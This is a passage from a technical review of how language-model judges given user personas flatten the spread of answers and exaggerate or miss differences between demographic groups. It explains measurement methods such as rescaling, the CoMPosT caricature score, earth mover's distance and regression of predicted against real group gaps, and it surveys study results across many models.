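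In Powdthavee's study, the six models that understated the spread of life satisfaction still predicted more variation in the groups where real answers varied more. Real answers varied most among the poorest respondents and generally less as income rose. To remove the difference in scale, Powdthavee divided each group's standard deviation by the average standard deviation in the same source, either the human data or that model's predictions. The poorest of the ten income groups was then 45% above average in the human data and 58% above in Claude Sonnet 5's predictions. The seventh group was 15% below average in the human data and 17% below in Claude's predictions. The decline with income was statistically indistinguishable from the human one in Claude's and DeepSeek's predictions, and somewhat too steep in the other four models'. All six models also predicted more varied answers among the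 unemployed, the less educated and people who feel little control over their lives, as in the real data.

If a judge shrinks every group's spread by the same factor c, an evaluator can correct the spread by keeping each group's mean prediction and multiplying every member's distance from that mean by 1/c. Claude's average standard deviation within an income group was 0.90 points, compared with 2.17 for people, so its multiplier would be about 2.4. An evaluator could estimate the multiplier from groups with human data and apply it to groups without any.

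Rescaling the spread by a single factor works only if the same factor fits every group, and the evidence shows that it doesn't. Powdthavee's tests rejected an exact match with the human pattern for all six models. Claude's predictions for the richest group were 22% more spread out than its average across groups, while the real answers had about average spread, so rescaling would leave that group's spread about 22% too wide. Differences between countries can be far larger. Ziaei's survey-trained model kept 50% of the human standard deviation overall, but 87% in Britain and 11% in Nigeria. Doubling the model's spread would bring Britain to 174% of the human figure and Nigeria to 22%.

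Rescaling also fails when a model's predictions don't vary, because multiplying a standard deviation of zero by any number still gives zero. Ziaei's model predicted that all 1,544 respondents would answer "never" when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. Kenyans' real answers had a standard deviation of 2.95 on the ten-point scale.

Even a perfect factor would not make the judge better at predicting individuals. Let s be the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to the human one, and r the correlation between predictions and real answers. If the mean is right, the average squared error, as a multiple of the human variance, is:

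1 + s² − 2rs

The digital twins' predictions had an average correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. At that correlation, if s (the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the answers) is 0.63, the mean squared error is 1.14 times the variance of the answers. Stretching the predictions until s equals 1 raises this to 1.60, whereas predicting the mean for everyone gives 1. Restoring the spread may help someone who wants to describe a group, but it makes a weak judge less accurate for personalized evaluation.

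Other ways of restoring the spread also made the answers match individuals less well. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, adjusted twins' personality answers to match the human distribution, and the correlation with the individuals' own answers fell in every setting. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. Its spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but it captured less than half as much of what was distinctive about a person's answers to particular questions.

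### Why the variety goes missing

Of the possible causes of lost variety, instruction tuning has the most direct evidence. Ziaei followed one model family through its training. The base model's standard deviation was 122% of the human one, and the first stage of instruction tuning cut that to 59% while raising accuracy by less than one percentage point. Later stages changed little. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in a task without personas, where models chose a number from 30 options. In all 15 pairs of models tested, the tuned version concentrated its probability more than the base version did. One base model gave its most likely number a probability of 18%, while its tuned version gave a different number 99%.

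Wang and colleagues trace the flattening further back, to the basic training objective, because it rewards a model for producing the more likely text. That argument is weaker, because a model does best on this objective when its predicted probabilities match real frequencies, including those of rare answers, and the answers from Ziaei's base model were too spread out rather than too narrow. Flattening doesn't require safety training either, since one of the flat models in the 2023 study, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was tuned on data from which its developer had removed moralizing answers.

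Peng and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the model's default answer outweighs the persona. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those of the same model with an empty persona and 0.252 away from the real person's. Any cautious predictor would show the same pattern, because its guesses stay near the middle while people's answers scatter. Suchecki and Florès's results point the other way, since their personas accounted for two to three times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's. The default seems to outweigh the persona mainly on questions with a socially approved answer. The clearest case is the question about wife-beating, for which GPT-4o also gave a single answer for everyone. An evaluator can check for this by running the judge with an empty persona and counting how many predictions change when the real personas are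 added.

Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word. Researchers often set it low for judges, and at zero the model never departs from that word, which could make its answers look more uniform than the underlying probabilities are. Raising the temperature usually helps little. When Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 in the survey-trained model, 3.7% of predictions changed and the spread went from 50% to 51% of the human figure. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports nearly constant answers all the way up to 2, and explains that when almost all the probability is on one answer, there is little else to sample. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 became incoherent at 1.4, and by then only the count of unusual words had reached the human level. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that a small persona-prompted model stayed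 too uniform even at high temperatures.

Raising the temperature does sometimes bring the variety of a model's answers closer to that of people's. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the variety of responses in a word-association task at a temperature of 2. Mistral scored 33.8 and Llama 27.5, not far below the human score of 38.4, though their associations also became less typical of people's. Qwen scored only 2.6. In an operations-management experiment, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) also found that a higher temperature brought a model's answers closer to the human distribution. A higher temperature can make answers more varied when the model still gives the alternatives some probability, but for a judge of individual users the extra variety is only noise.

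## Testing whether the judge exaggerates differences between groups

Judges often write a reason for each verdict. On the phone question, a judge might write that a retired man wants something simple and has no interest in processors. If it gives much the same reason for every retired user, including the one who spent his career in telecommunications, it is describing the label "retired" instead of comparing the two answers. An evaluator can check the written reasons for this before collecting any human ratings. But the judge's ratings decide which system wins, and only a comparison with real people's ratings can show whether the judge's ratings exaggerate differences between groups.

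### Caricature in written reasons

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures caricature in text that a model writes as a particular kind of person. It defines a caricature as an exaggeration of whatever sets its subject apart. Text therefore counts as caricature only if it differs from what the model writes without a persona (individuation) and leans towards what the model writes about the persona in general (exaggeration). Applying the method to a judge's reasons in the phone example takes six steps.

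1. Collect default-persona texts: reasons on behalf of "a person", with the phone question but no profile.
2. Collect default-topic texts: whatever the model writes as a retired man when the prompt contains no question.
3. Collect the reasons under test, with both the profile and the question. Cheng and colleagues generated 100 texts for each condition.
4. Turn every text into an embedding, and train a classifier on 80% of the texts to tell the reasons under test from the default-persona texts. Its accuracy on the other 20% is the individuation score. At about 50%, the persona has made no detectable difference and the test can stop.
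5. Find the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic texts, and those that are significantly more common in the default-persona texts. Represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtract the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words. The result is the persona-topic axis, a direction that runs from phones towards retired men.
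6. Measure how closely each text follows this axis by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one, and average the results for each set of texts.

The exaggeration score puts the reasons under test on a scale between the two defaults:

(c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀)

Here c is the average similarity for the reasons under test, c₀ for the default-persona texts and c₁ for the default-topic texts. If c₀ is −0.2, c₁ is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The reasons are then 60% of the way from ordinary writing about phones to generic writing about retired men.

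Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 with 15 personas, in online forum comments and interview answers. The classifier could recognize every persona, with accuracy above 95% for all of them in the interviews, so only the exaggeration score showed differences between them. In the forum comments, that score was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and among the lowest for "man" and "woman". When GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, it focused on identity. Broad topics such as health and relationships produced more caricature than specific ones. This is mildly encouraging for the use of models as judges, because a judge's reasons concern two particular answers. These results are for a 2023 model, but the method works on any model.

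The score is calculated without any human writing, so an evaluator can't use it to learn whether real retired men would also mention eyesight and large buttons when asked about phones. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. "Woman" was one of the least caricatured personas, but when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic given, it described her delight in a new vacuum cleaner. A judge's stated reason may have little to do with what produced its verdict, so a high score is mainly a reason to check the ratings.

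### Differences that people don't show

A judge can also predict differences between groups that don't differ at all. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tested for this in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, using 12 images with no agreed meaning (four inkblots and eight abstract artworks). They asked 300 people what objects, concepts and feeling the images brought to mind. For each of five pairs of opposite groups, another 300 people predicted what members of the two groups would say. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks. The two models then tried to guess the group from the associations alone, where chance accuracy is 50%.

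The table shows how often GPT-4o mini guessed correctly for three of the pairs.

| Source of the associations | Republican or Democrat | Man or woman | Morning or night person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering for themselves | 49.3% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| People predicting the groups' answers | 65.0% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, told that it belongs to the group | 50.5% | 50.9% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini predicting the groups' answers | 90.4% | 84.9% | 97.0% |

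Zhao and colleagues found that people exaggerate differences between groups when they predict other people's answers, and that the model exaggerated them much more. The model exaggerated much less when the prompt told it to be a Republican than when the prompt asked what Republicans would say. The study did not test judges, but many judge prompts resemble the prediction task because they ask which answer "this user" would prefer. An evaluator can try both wordings and compare the gaps between groups.

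The near-chance figures for people's own answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a language model did the guessing and may recognize stereotypes more easily than real differences that don't match them. The researchers also told the human predictors, falsely, that studies had found differences between the groups, and gave the models the same prompt. Both models are small and dated. Still, the invented differences persisted after the researchers fine-tuned a model on participants' own answers.

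### Measuring what a profile does to ratings

For ratings, the most direct evidence comes from Occhipinti and colleagues, who compared models' ratings with human ones. They tested 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets. The human data were 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts by 971 annotators whose gender, age, race and education were known. Each model rated the texts on a five-point scale, first without a profile and then with profiles that stated one or two of those attributes.

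They compared distributions by Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), which counts how much probability has to move and how far. Moving 10% of the probability by one point on the scale costs 0.1, and moving it by four points costs 0.4. Total variation distance would charge the same for both. For five ratings:

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

Pₖ is the predicted share of ratings at or below point k, and Qₖ is the real share. The largest possible earth mover's distance (EMD) is 4, so the similarity score is s = 1 − EMD/4, which is 1 for a perfect match. The effect of a profile is Δs, the score with the profile minus the score without it, both measured against the same group's ratings.

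The angry Reddit comment that four men and four women rated is a small test case. The table shows the women's ratings and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions, both as the share at or below each point on the rating scale.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Model, woman profile | 84% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Model, no profile | 0% | 7% | 47% | 99% |

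With the woman profile, the model's ratings differ from the women's by 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25. These differences add up to 1.30, so s is 0.675. Without a profile, they add up to 1.45, and s is about 0.64. Δs is therefore about +0.04, so the profile brought the model's ratings slightly closer to the women's.

But on this same comment, the model predicted a wide gap between men and women, although their real averages are equal. On the scale from 0 to 1, the women's average was 0.375, while the model's was 0.62 without a profile and 0.05 with one. The profile replaced an overestimate with a larger underestimate. A positive Δs therefore doesn't prove that a profile conveys a group's views. The evaluator also has to compare the average ratings under different profiles with the groups' real averages.

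### What happened on offensiveness

Occhipinti and colleagues made that comparison across the whole dataset. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings averaged 0.052 above the mean of all annotators, on a scale with points 0.25 apart. A Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned judges by 0.080, about 1.5 times the real difference. Women's ratings averaged only 0.003 above the mean, but a woman's profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. For Black women, the real difference was 0.061 and the judges' shift was 0.104.

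The profiles also made the judges match some groups less well. Averaged over the three tasks, a Black profile lowered tuned judges' similarity to Black annotators by 0.033. On offensiveness alone, similarity fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one point further from the annotators' ratings. Averaged over the three tasks, similarity rose slightly for White annotators and for men. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so they don't show in the overall average.

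Base models did better in this respect, with profiles improving the match for ten of the eleven models and, on average, for every group. Base models spread their probability widely, which can raise s without capturing anything about the group, so the researchers also counted how often a model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. The base models' average gain was 0.032 on this measure, compared with 0.014 on s. The base models' better results suggest that instruction tuning is one source of the uneven effects, though base models are still awkward to use as judges.

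Larger models didn't make better use of profiles. Among tuned models, size correlated strongly with similarity to annotators when no profile was present (r = 0.85). Across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation with Δs (r = 0.016). A larger judge may therefore be more accurate about the text without better predicting how reactions differ between groups.

### When the judge is wrong before it sees the profile

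Comparing a profile's effect with a group's distance from the human mean assumes that the judge's average rating is accurate without a profile. This assumption failed for politeness, where judges without profiles gave an average rating of 0.38 and people gave 0.58. Most profiles raised the judges' ratings, and the more they raised them, the better the ratings matched people's (r = 0.75). But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group differed from the human mean. The improvement came mainly from correcting the judges' low average, and a profile with no information about the group could have had the same effect.

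For offensiveness, raising the ratings made the match worse (r = −0.93). Base models overrated offensiveness without a profile, and most profiles lowered the ratings, so part of the profiles' gain also came from correcting a general error.

Subtracting one profile's effect from another's cancels any effect common to both. The table shows these differences, calculated from the average shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues published. A positive number means that the group named first gave higher ratings, or that the judge predicted it would.

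| Task and comparison | Real gap | Instruction-tuned judges | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
| Offensiveness, woman minus man | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 | +0.019 |
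| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.018 | +0.008 |
| Intimacy, woman minus man | +0.029 | +0.014 | +0.008 |

Tuned judges still exaggerated group differences on offensiveness. They overstated the gap between Black and White annotators by about half and produced a gap between women and men that hardly exists, while base models came close to the real racial gap.

On politeness, the tuned judges' ratings were 0.022 lower with an Asian profile than with a White profile, close to the real gap of 0.026 between Asian and White annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues report that the Asian profile moved politeness ratings in the wrong direction, because it raised the judges' ratings by 0.029 although Asian annotators rated 0.027 below the mean. But the White profile raised the ratings even more. The judges reverse the gap between Black and White annotators on politeness and the gap between Asian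 and White annotators on intimacy. They also understate the gap between women and men on intimacy.

The same judges can therefore exaggerate, match, shrink or reverse a gap, depending on the task and the groups. These differences have no published error margins, so the small ones are weak evidence.

### How strong the evidence on ratings is

The average text had only six judgments across all groups, and for Black and Asian annotators there was often just one per text. A single rating can't show how a group's ratings are distributed, and with so few ratings, s rewards flattening. Suppose a quarter of a group would choose 2, half would choose 3 and a quarter would choose 4. If the evaluator samples one member per text, a judge that predicts exactly these shares has an average s of 0.81, while a judge that puts all its probability on 3 averages 0.875.

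Occhipinti and colleagues resampled annotators and models together and found a 95% interval of 0.020 to 0.048 for the loss on Black profiles. When they counted only matches between the most likely rating and the group's most common one, the effect kept the same direction in 14 of 16 groups. The loss for Black annotators is therefore unlikely to come from sparse data alone.

The gains for majority groups are less certain. In a second version of the prompt, an interviewer asked about the annotator's background, and the model's side of the exchange gave it in the first person. With this wording, profiles had a negative average effect in tuned models for all sixteen groups, including White annotators and men. The pattern of profiles helping majorities and hurting minorities therefore appeared with only one of the two wordings, though the harm to Black annotators appeared with both.

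The ratings were also token probabilities from a single pass, so no model could reason before answering. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities often misrepresent the answer that an instruction-tuned model then writes, especially when it might refuse. The five options held at least 99.7% of the probability in every tuned model, so refusal is not a problem here. But Occhipinti and colleagues did not compare the probabilities with written answers, so a judge that states a distribution, or reasons first, needs to be tested separately.

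A judge without a profile is not a neutral baseline either. Tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by 0.047 on average. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that the gap between annotators' offensiveness ratings and those of GPT-4o and Claude grew by 0.01 points per year of annotator age, but it found no such effect for politeness. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examined about 220,000 annotations in five offensive-language datasets and found that the effects of race varied between datasets. Text difficulty, annotator sensitivity and agreement within a group explained more of the variation than demographics did. A poor match with a group may therefore reflect harder texts or more disagreement within the group, so the evaluator should have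 the groups rate the same items.

### Exaggerated gaps in survey answers

Exaggeration also appears in survey studies of newer, more capable models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026, *When Synthetic Users Fail*) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models the demographics of real respondents to an American survey and to the World Values Survey. They calculated how much of the variation in answers group membership explained. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The frontier models relied on group labels at least as much as the Llama model with 8 billion parameters did.

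Flattening can produce much of the rise from 1.5% to 67%, so the rise is not by itself evidence of extreme caricature. In the phone example, the group explains about 1% of the variance in real ratings. Suppose a judge kept the 4-point gap between groups but cut the standard deviation within them from 20 points to 2. The between-group variance would then be 4 out of a total of 8, or 50%, even though the judge had not exaggerated the gap. An evaluator should therefore report the gap in points alongside the share of variance.

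Chen and colleagues measured the gaps between groups directly, and the models inflated them two- to fourfold. In up to 41% of cases on the World Values Survey, models also showed a split between groups that real people didn't show. So these models exaggerate as well, though by much less than the shares of variance suggest.

People's guesses about other groups aren't a reliable standard for the judge. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions about Republicans and Democrats with the parties' real answers and with human participants' predictions. The models generally predicted larger differences between the parties than the real answers showed or the human participants predicted. If an evaluator hires outsiders to guess retired users' ratings, the resulting benchmark will probably exaggerate the gap between retired users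 and others, and a judge could match it and still be wrong.

The wording of the persona can create or remove the exaggeration. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned real respondents' answers to the American National Election Studies into personas. They described a respondent as loving any party, person or organization that the respondent had rated 90 or above out of 100, and hating any rated 10 or below. GPT-4o mini then answered as each respondent. In its answers, the gap in warmth between the respondent's own party and the other party was 15 points larger than in the real answers. Removing the love and hate statements reduced the gap to its real value, and also removing party membership and past votes reduced it below that value.

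That success didn't carry over to other questions. When the researchers removed the love and hate statements, the model still almost always attributed good traits to its own party and bad ones to the other. This pattern weakened only when they also removed party membership. Agreement on one question therefore can't validate a persona for another, so the test has to use the same persona format and kind of question as the evaluation.

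### Judges that hardly react

Personas don't always have a large effect. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) asked six models to grade how relevant documents were to search queries. They chose task roles, such as a subject expert, a fact-checker and a professional search rater, instead of demographic ones. One type of role was deliberately mismatched to the query. For example, the judge was given the role of a nightclub interior designer for a query about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing.

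Most of the larger judges gave nearly the same grades with a persona as without one. On a collection of 54 mostly short, factual queries, adding a persona to a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge moved search systems by an average of 0.8 places in the ranking. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the average was 5.2 places, and the judge's grades agreed less with human ones under every persona. GPT-4o's grades changed more than those of the other larger models, and on a second collection with longer, more open questions, every persona took them further from the human grades on average.

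This study doesn't contradict the findings on offensiveness, because the roles and the task were different. A reader's identity should matter less when judging whether a document answers a query than when judging whether a joke is offensive. The judges also ran at a temperature of zero, so a persona could have shifted the underlying probabilities without changing the grade. More importantly, the study had no grades from actual fact-checkers or nightclub designers, so nobody can say whether those groups agree or how far the judges' grades should have moved.

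*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) used human data by group to check whether pairs of groups that disagree more in reality also disagree more in a model's answers. The correlation was −0.37 for GPT-4o on how likeable websites are, and about −0.30 for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model on moral dilemmas. The models often gave similar answers for groups that strongly disagree, and profiles with many attributes became harder to tell apart in the models' internal representations. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so these results mainly show that the models misjudged which groups disagree more.

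### Telling exaggeration from no response

To distinguish these failures, an evaluator needs many responses for which the real gap between the groups varies. Members of both groups rate every response, and the judge rates each one under both profiles, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. For each response, the evaluator subtracts the young users' average rating from the retired users' average, once for the people and once for the judge. Ratings or stated probabilities work better here than forced choices, which can widen a gap even when the judge is accurate.

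The evaluator then plots the judge's predicted gaps against the real ones and fits a straight line. The slope is how much the predicted gap changes for each point of real gap, and the intercept is the predicted gap when the real gap is zero. The gaps in this invented example are in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
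| Real gap | 20 | 4 | 0 | −10 | | |
| Judge that exaggerates | 40 | 8 | 0 | −20 | 2 | 0 |
| Judge that doesn't respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge that adds a fixed stereotype | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Judge that reverses differences | −20 | −4 | 0 | 10 | −1 | 0 |

A faithful judge would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The average gap can't replace the line. The real gaps here average only 3.5 points because positive and negative gaps partly cancel, so a judge that predicted 3.5 for every response would match the average but miss every difference between responses. The ratio of predicted to real gaps is also a poor summary when the real gap is near zero. For women's ratings of offensiveness, 0.039 divided by 0.003 gives 13, which reflects the tiny denominator more than the size of the judge's error.

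A flat line has several possible causes. If the real gaps are all close to zero, the flat line may be correct, and these items can't test whether the judge's ratings would change when they should. If the real gaps vary, the evaluator can check whether individual ratings change at all when the profile changes. If they never do, the judge is ignoring the profile, and if they change in ways unrelated to the real gaps, it is using the profile badly.

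Noise in the human ratings also lowers the slope. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between two groups of ten people has a standard error of about 9 points. With real gaps as varied as those in the table, a perfectly faithful judge would have an expected slope of about 0.6. With 100 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 3 points and the expected slope rises to 0.94. So a slope below 1 in a small study is weak evidence that a judge underreacts, but noise in the human ratings can't easily explain a slope clearly above 1.

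## Choosing what to tell the judge about the user

In the phone example, the judge had only the man's demographics. He could also have written down what he wants from an answer, shared an old conversation, or picked the better answer in a few other pairs. Each of these would take time or reduce his privacy, and extra information doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate.

A judge with no persona needs no information about the user, but it gives everyone the same verdict, so it can't tell who would want the processor comparison and who wouldn't. It can still predict individuals better than a judge that misuses a persona. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) had five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters predict how people had labelled texts in five tasks. They tried prompts with every combination of the demographic facts on record, as well as prompts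 with none. On politeness, four of the five models agreed best with people when the prompt had no demographics. Adding race cut a small Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Toxicity was the main exception, where demographics improved agreement for four of the five models. A small Qwen model's agreement rose from 0.157 to 0.294 when the prompt included the annotator's age, LGBTQ status and view of religion's importance.

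### One label, then several

A judge given only one label for the user relies on what it associates with that group. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) checked those associations against 15 Pew surveys. The study had eight models estimate how 1,000 Americans matching a description would divide among the possible answers, then compared the estimates with the answers of real respondents who matched it.

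The same model could exaggerate the effect of one label and miss the effect of another. On worry about paying bills, 22% of Americans earning $100,000 or more would have to change their answers to match the general population. GPT-4o-mini shifted its prediction for high earners in the right direction, but by 55%. On worry about jobs, the real difference between Hispanic respondents and the population was 23%, but the model predicted no difference.

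Adding a second label should narrow the description, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos used the models' errors to check whether it did. Suppose a question has three possible answers. Given only the label "retired", a model's errors on the three answers are +10, 0 and −10 points, where plus means an overestimate and minus an underestimate. Given only "graduate", they are 0, +10 and −10. If the model uses both labels for retired graduates, the errors should add up to +10, +10 and −20. If they are still +10, 0 and −10, the model is effectively using only "retired".

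For personas with two labels, the error was closer to one label's error than to the sum of both in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, where a case is one subgroup and one question. Some of these matches could arise by chance, since either label can be the closer match. In artificial data, a single label was the closer match in 40% of cases when both labels combined and in 84% when only one label had any effect. GPT-4o-mini's 78% is therefore close to what a model that used one label would produce. With three labels, the sum of all three errors was the best match in only 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 67% in artificial data where all three combined.

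Among real people, the shift in opinion for a two-label group was close to the sum of the shifts for each label, so the models failed to reproduce a simple pattern. Which label a model kept had little to do with which one mattered more. Models kept gender too often and dropped race and religion too often, although race and religion had the largest effects on real answers. Telling a model to integrate both identities, or to reason first, didn't help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved like the older models on the two surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave them.

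A judge given a profile with seven facts may therefore use only one or two of them, and the evaluator won't know which. But the predictions were inaccurate mainly because the model's predictions for each single label were already wrong, not because it ignored labels. When the researchers added up GPT-4o-mini's own single-label predictions, the result was slightly worse than its ordinary two-label prediction. When they added up the true single-label distributions instead, the average error fell from 0.238 to 0.062. The study isn't evidence of flattening within groups, because the models' stated distributions of answers within a group were wider than the real ones.

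Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested how longer profiles affect agreement with annotators. Agreement usually peaked with one to three attributes, and the full set of eight was never best. Part of that peak is probably luck, because they report the best combination of each size, and eight attributes make 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, which gives the sets of three far more chances to score well. A safer conclusion is that evaluators should not assume the full profile is best. They also cannot choose attributes by how strongly those attributes influence people. Across five models and five tasks, the attributes that best predicted human labels were not reliably the ones that helped in a prompt.

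Richer descriptions also made little difference in a study of design preferences. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 tests in which organizations had asked 2,073 people to choose between designs such as app screens and notifications. They gave GPT-4.1 the designs and a description of the whole audience, including its demographics, personality traits and relevant experience. The simulated choices differed significantly from the real ones in 44% of 78 tasks, compared with 46% when the description was featureless.

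This is weaker evidence against detailed personas than it first appears. Some tests had no demographic target, so the researchers filled in general-population figures, which gave the model little information about the actual participants. The comparison also varied the description of an audience, not of one person. When GPT-4.1 simulated participants one at a time from their individual details, its choices differed significantly from the real distribution in 91% of tasks, and normalized entropy fell to 0.28, compared with 0.86 for people. A collection of best guesses will often vary this little even when each guess is reasonable. All the measures compared distributions, so they can't show whether each simulated person made the same choice as the real participant.

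### From a profile to a conversation

A user's earlier conversations might show the judge what a profile leaves out. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this with 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and seven models, which answered 55 survey questions for each respondent. The models had one of three inputs:

- no information about the respondent
- a profile with age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status
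- a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which GPT-5 had played the respondent

The researchers measured alignment by correlating the model's 55 answers with each respondent's own, then averaging over respondents. They also defined a homogenization rate to test whether the model was describing the person or the person's group. For one label, such as an age group, the calculation has three steps.

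1. Find the group's centre, which is the median real answer to each question.
2. Measure how far the person's own 55 answers are from the centre, and how far the model's 55 answers are from it.
3. Count the person if the model's answers are closer.

The rate is the share of people counted, averaged over the six attributes. It is about 50% when another randomly chosen member of the group answers instead of the model, and Zhong and colleagues treat that as the human baseline.

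A model that gives everyone middling answers could have a high rate without using the profile. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among respondents 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If the real rate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the model's answers are close to the centre of the respondent's own group in particular. Five models passed this test on all six attributes.

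In the table, the figures for conversations average the two topics.

| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
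| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles raised alignment for five of the seven models, and four of those five had homogenization rates of 67% or more. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by stereotyping, and that conversations partly undo the stereotyping.

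The rate can't establish the first of these claims by itself. If a judge is given only a person's group, its best prediction is the group's centre. Its distance from the centre is then zero, so its homogenization rate is 100%, and it would also pass the permutation test. A judge given more information would also have a high rate. If its predictions captured 20% of the variance within the group, they would typically lie about 45% (√0.2) as far from the centre as the person's real answers do. The 50% baseline isn't a sensible target either. A judge could reach it by using a random group member's answers as its prediction for each user, but this would roughly double the squared error of always predicting the group's mean.

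So the rate measures how much a model relies on the group, but we need other evidence to tell whether it relies too much. There is such evidence for some models. Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 69.4% with profiles but predicted people better without them. Five models also exaggerated the distances between groups, QwQ-32B by 77%, which a good predictor wouldn't do. But GPT-5.1, with one of the highest rates, slightly understated those distances while its alignment rose a little, so its 80.8% rate is compatible with a reasonable use of six demographic facts.

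The fall to 32.4% with conversations doesn't prove that personalization improved, because GPT-5.1's alignment also fell, to 0.557, lower than with no information at all. Its answers became less typical of the group but no more like the person's. This is unsurprising, because Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 play the respondent from the demographic profile alone, so the conversation couldn't reveal how that respondent differed from others with the same profile. They also described the judge as a chatbot that gives personalized responses when they supplied a profile, but told it to adopt the user's perspective when they supplied a conversation. Some of the difference may come from that wording.

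A rate below 50% suggests that the model's answers are usually further from the centre than people's own. But all seven models' answers were still closer to the centre after a conversation when measured by the average difference in distance. Both can be true if a minority of respondents are very far from the centre, but the apparent conflict is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM. For three of four models, answers were clearly further from the group centres when the model was given the conversation than when it was given the profile. This check involved no simulated user, but it measured only distance from the centre, not agreement with the participants' own answers. Conversation length affected the rate for some models. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was still above 80% after three turns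 but fell to 24% after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70% throughout.

A real past conversation could still help a judge. If the retired man had once asked about base stations and signal loss, that chat would show that he might welcome technical detail. A past chat could also mislead the judge, because a person who wanted a long explanation of a pension may want a short answer about a phone.

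### Values in the user's own words

A statement of values is short and can contain information that no demographic label does, but it doesn't bear directly on the task. Someone who values honesty and independence could prefer either answer to the phone question. In PRISM-X, simulated users whose personas included such statements still predicted individual rankings poorly.

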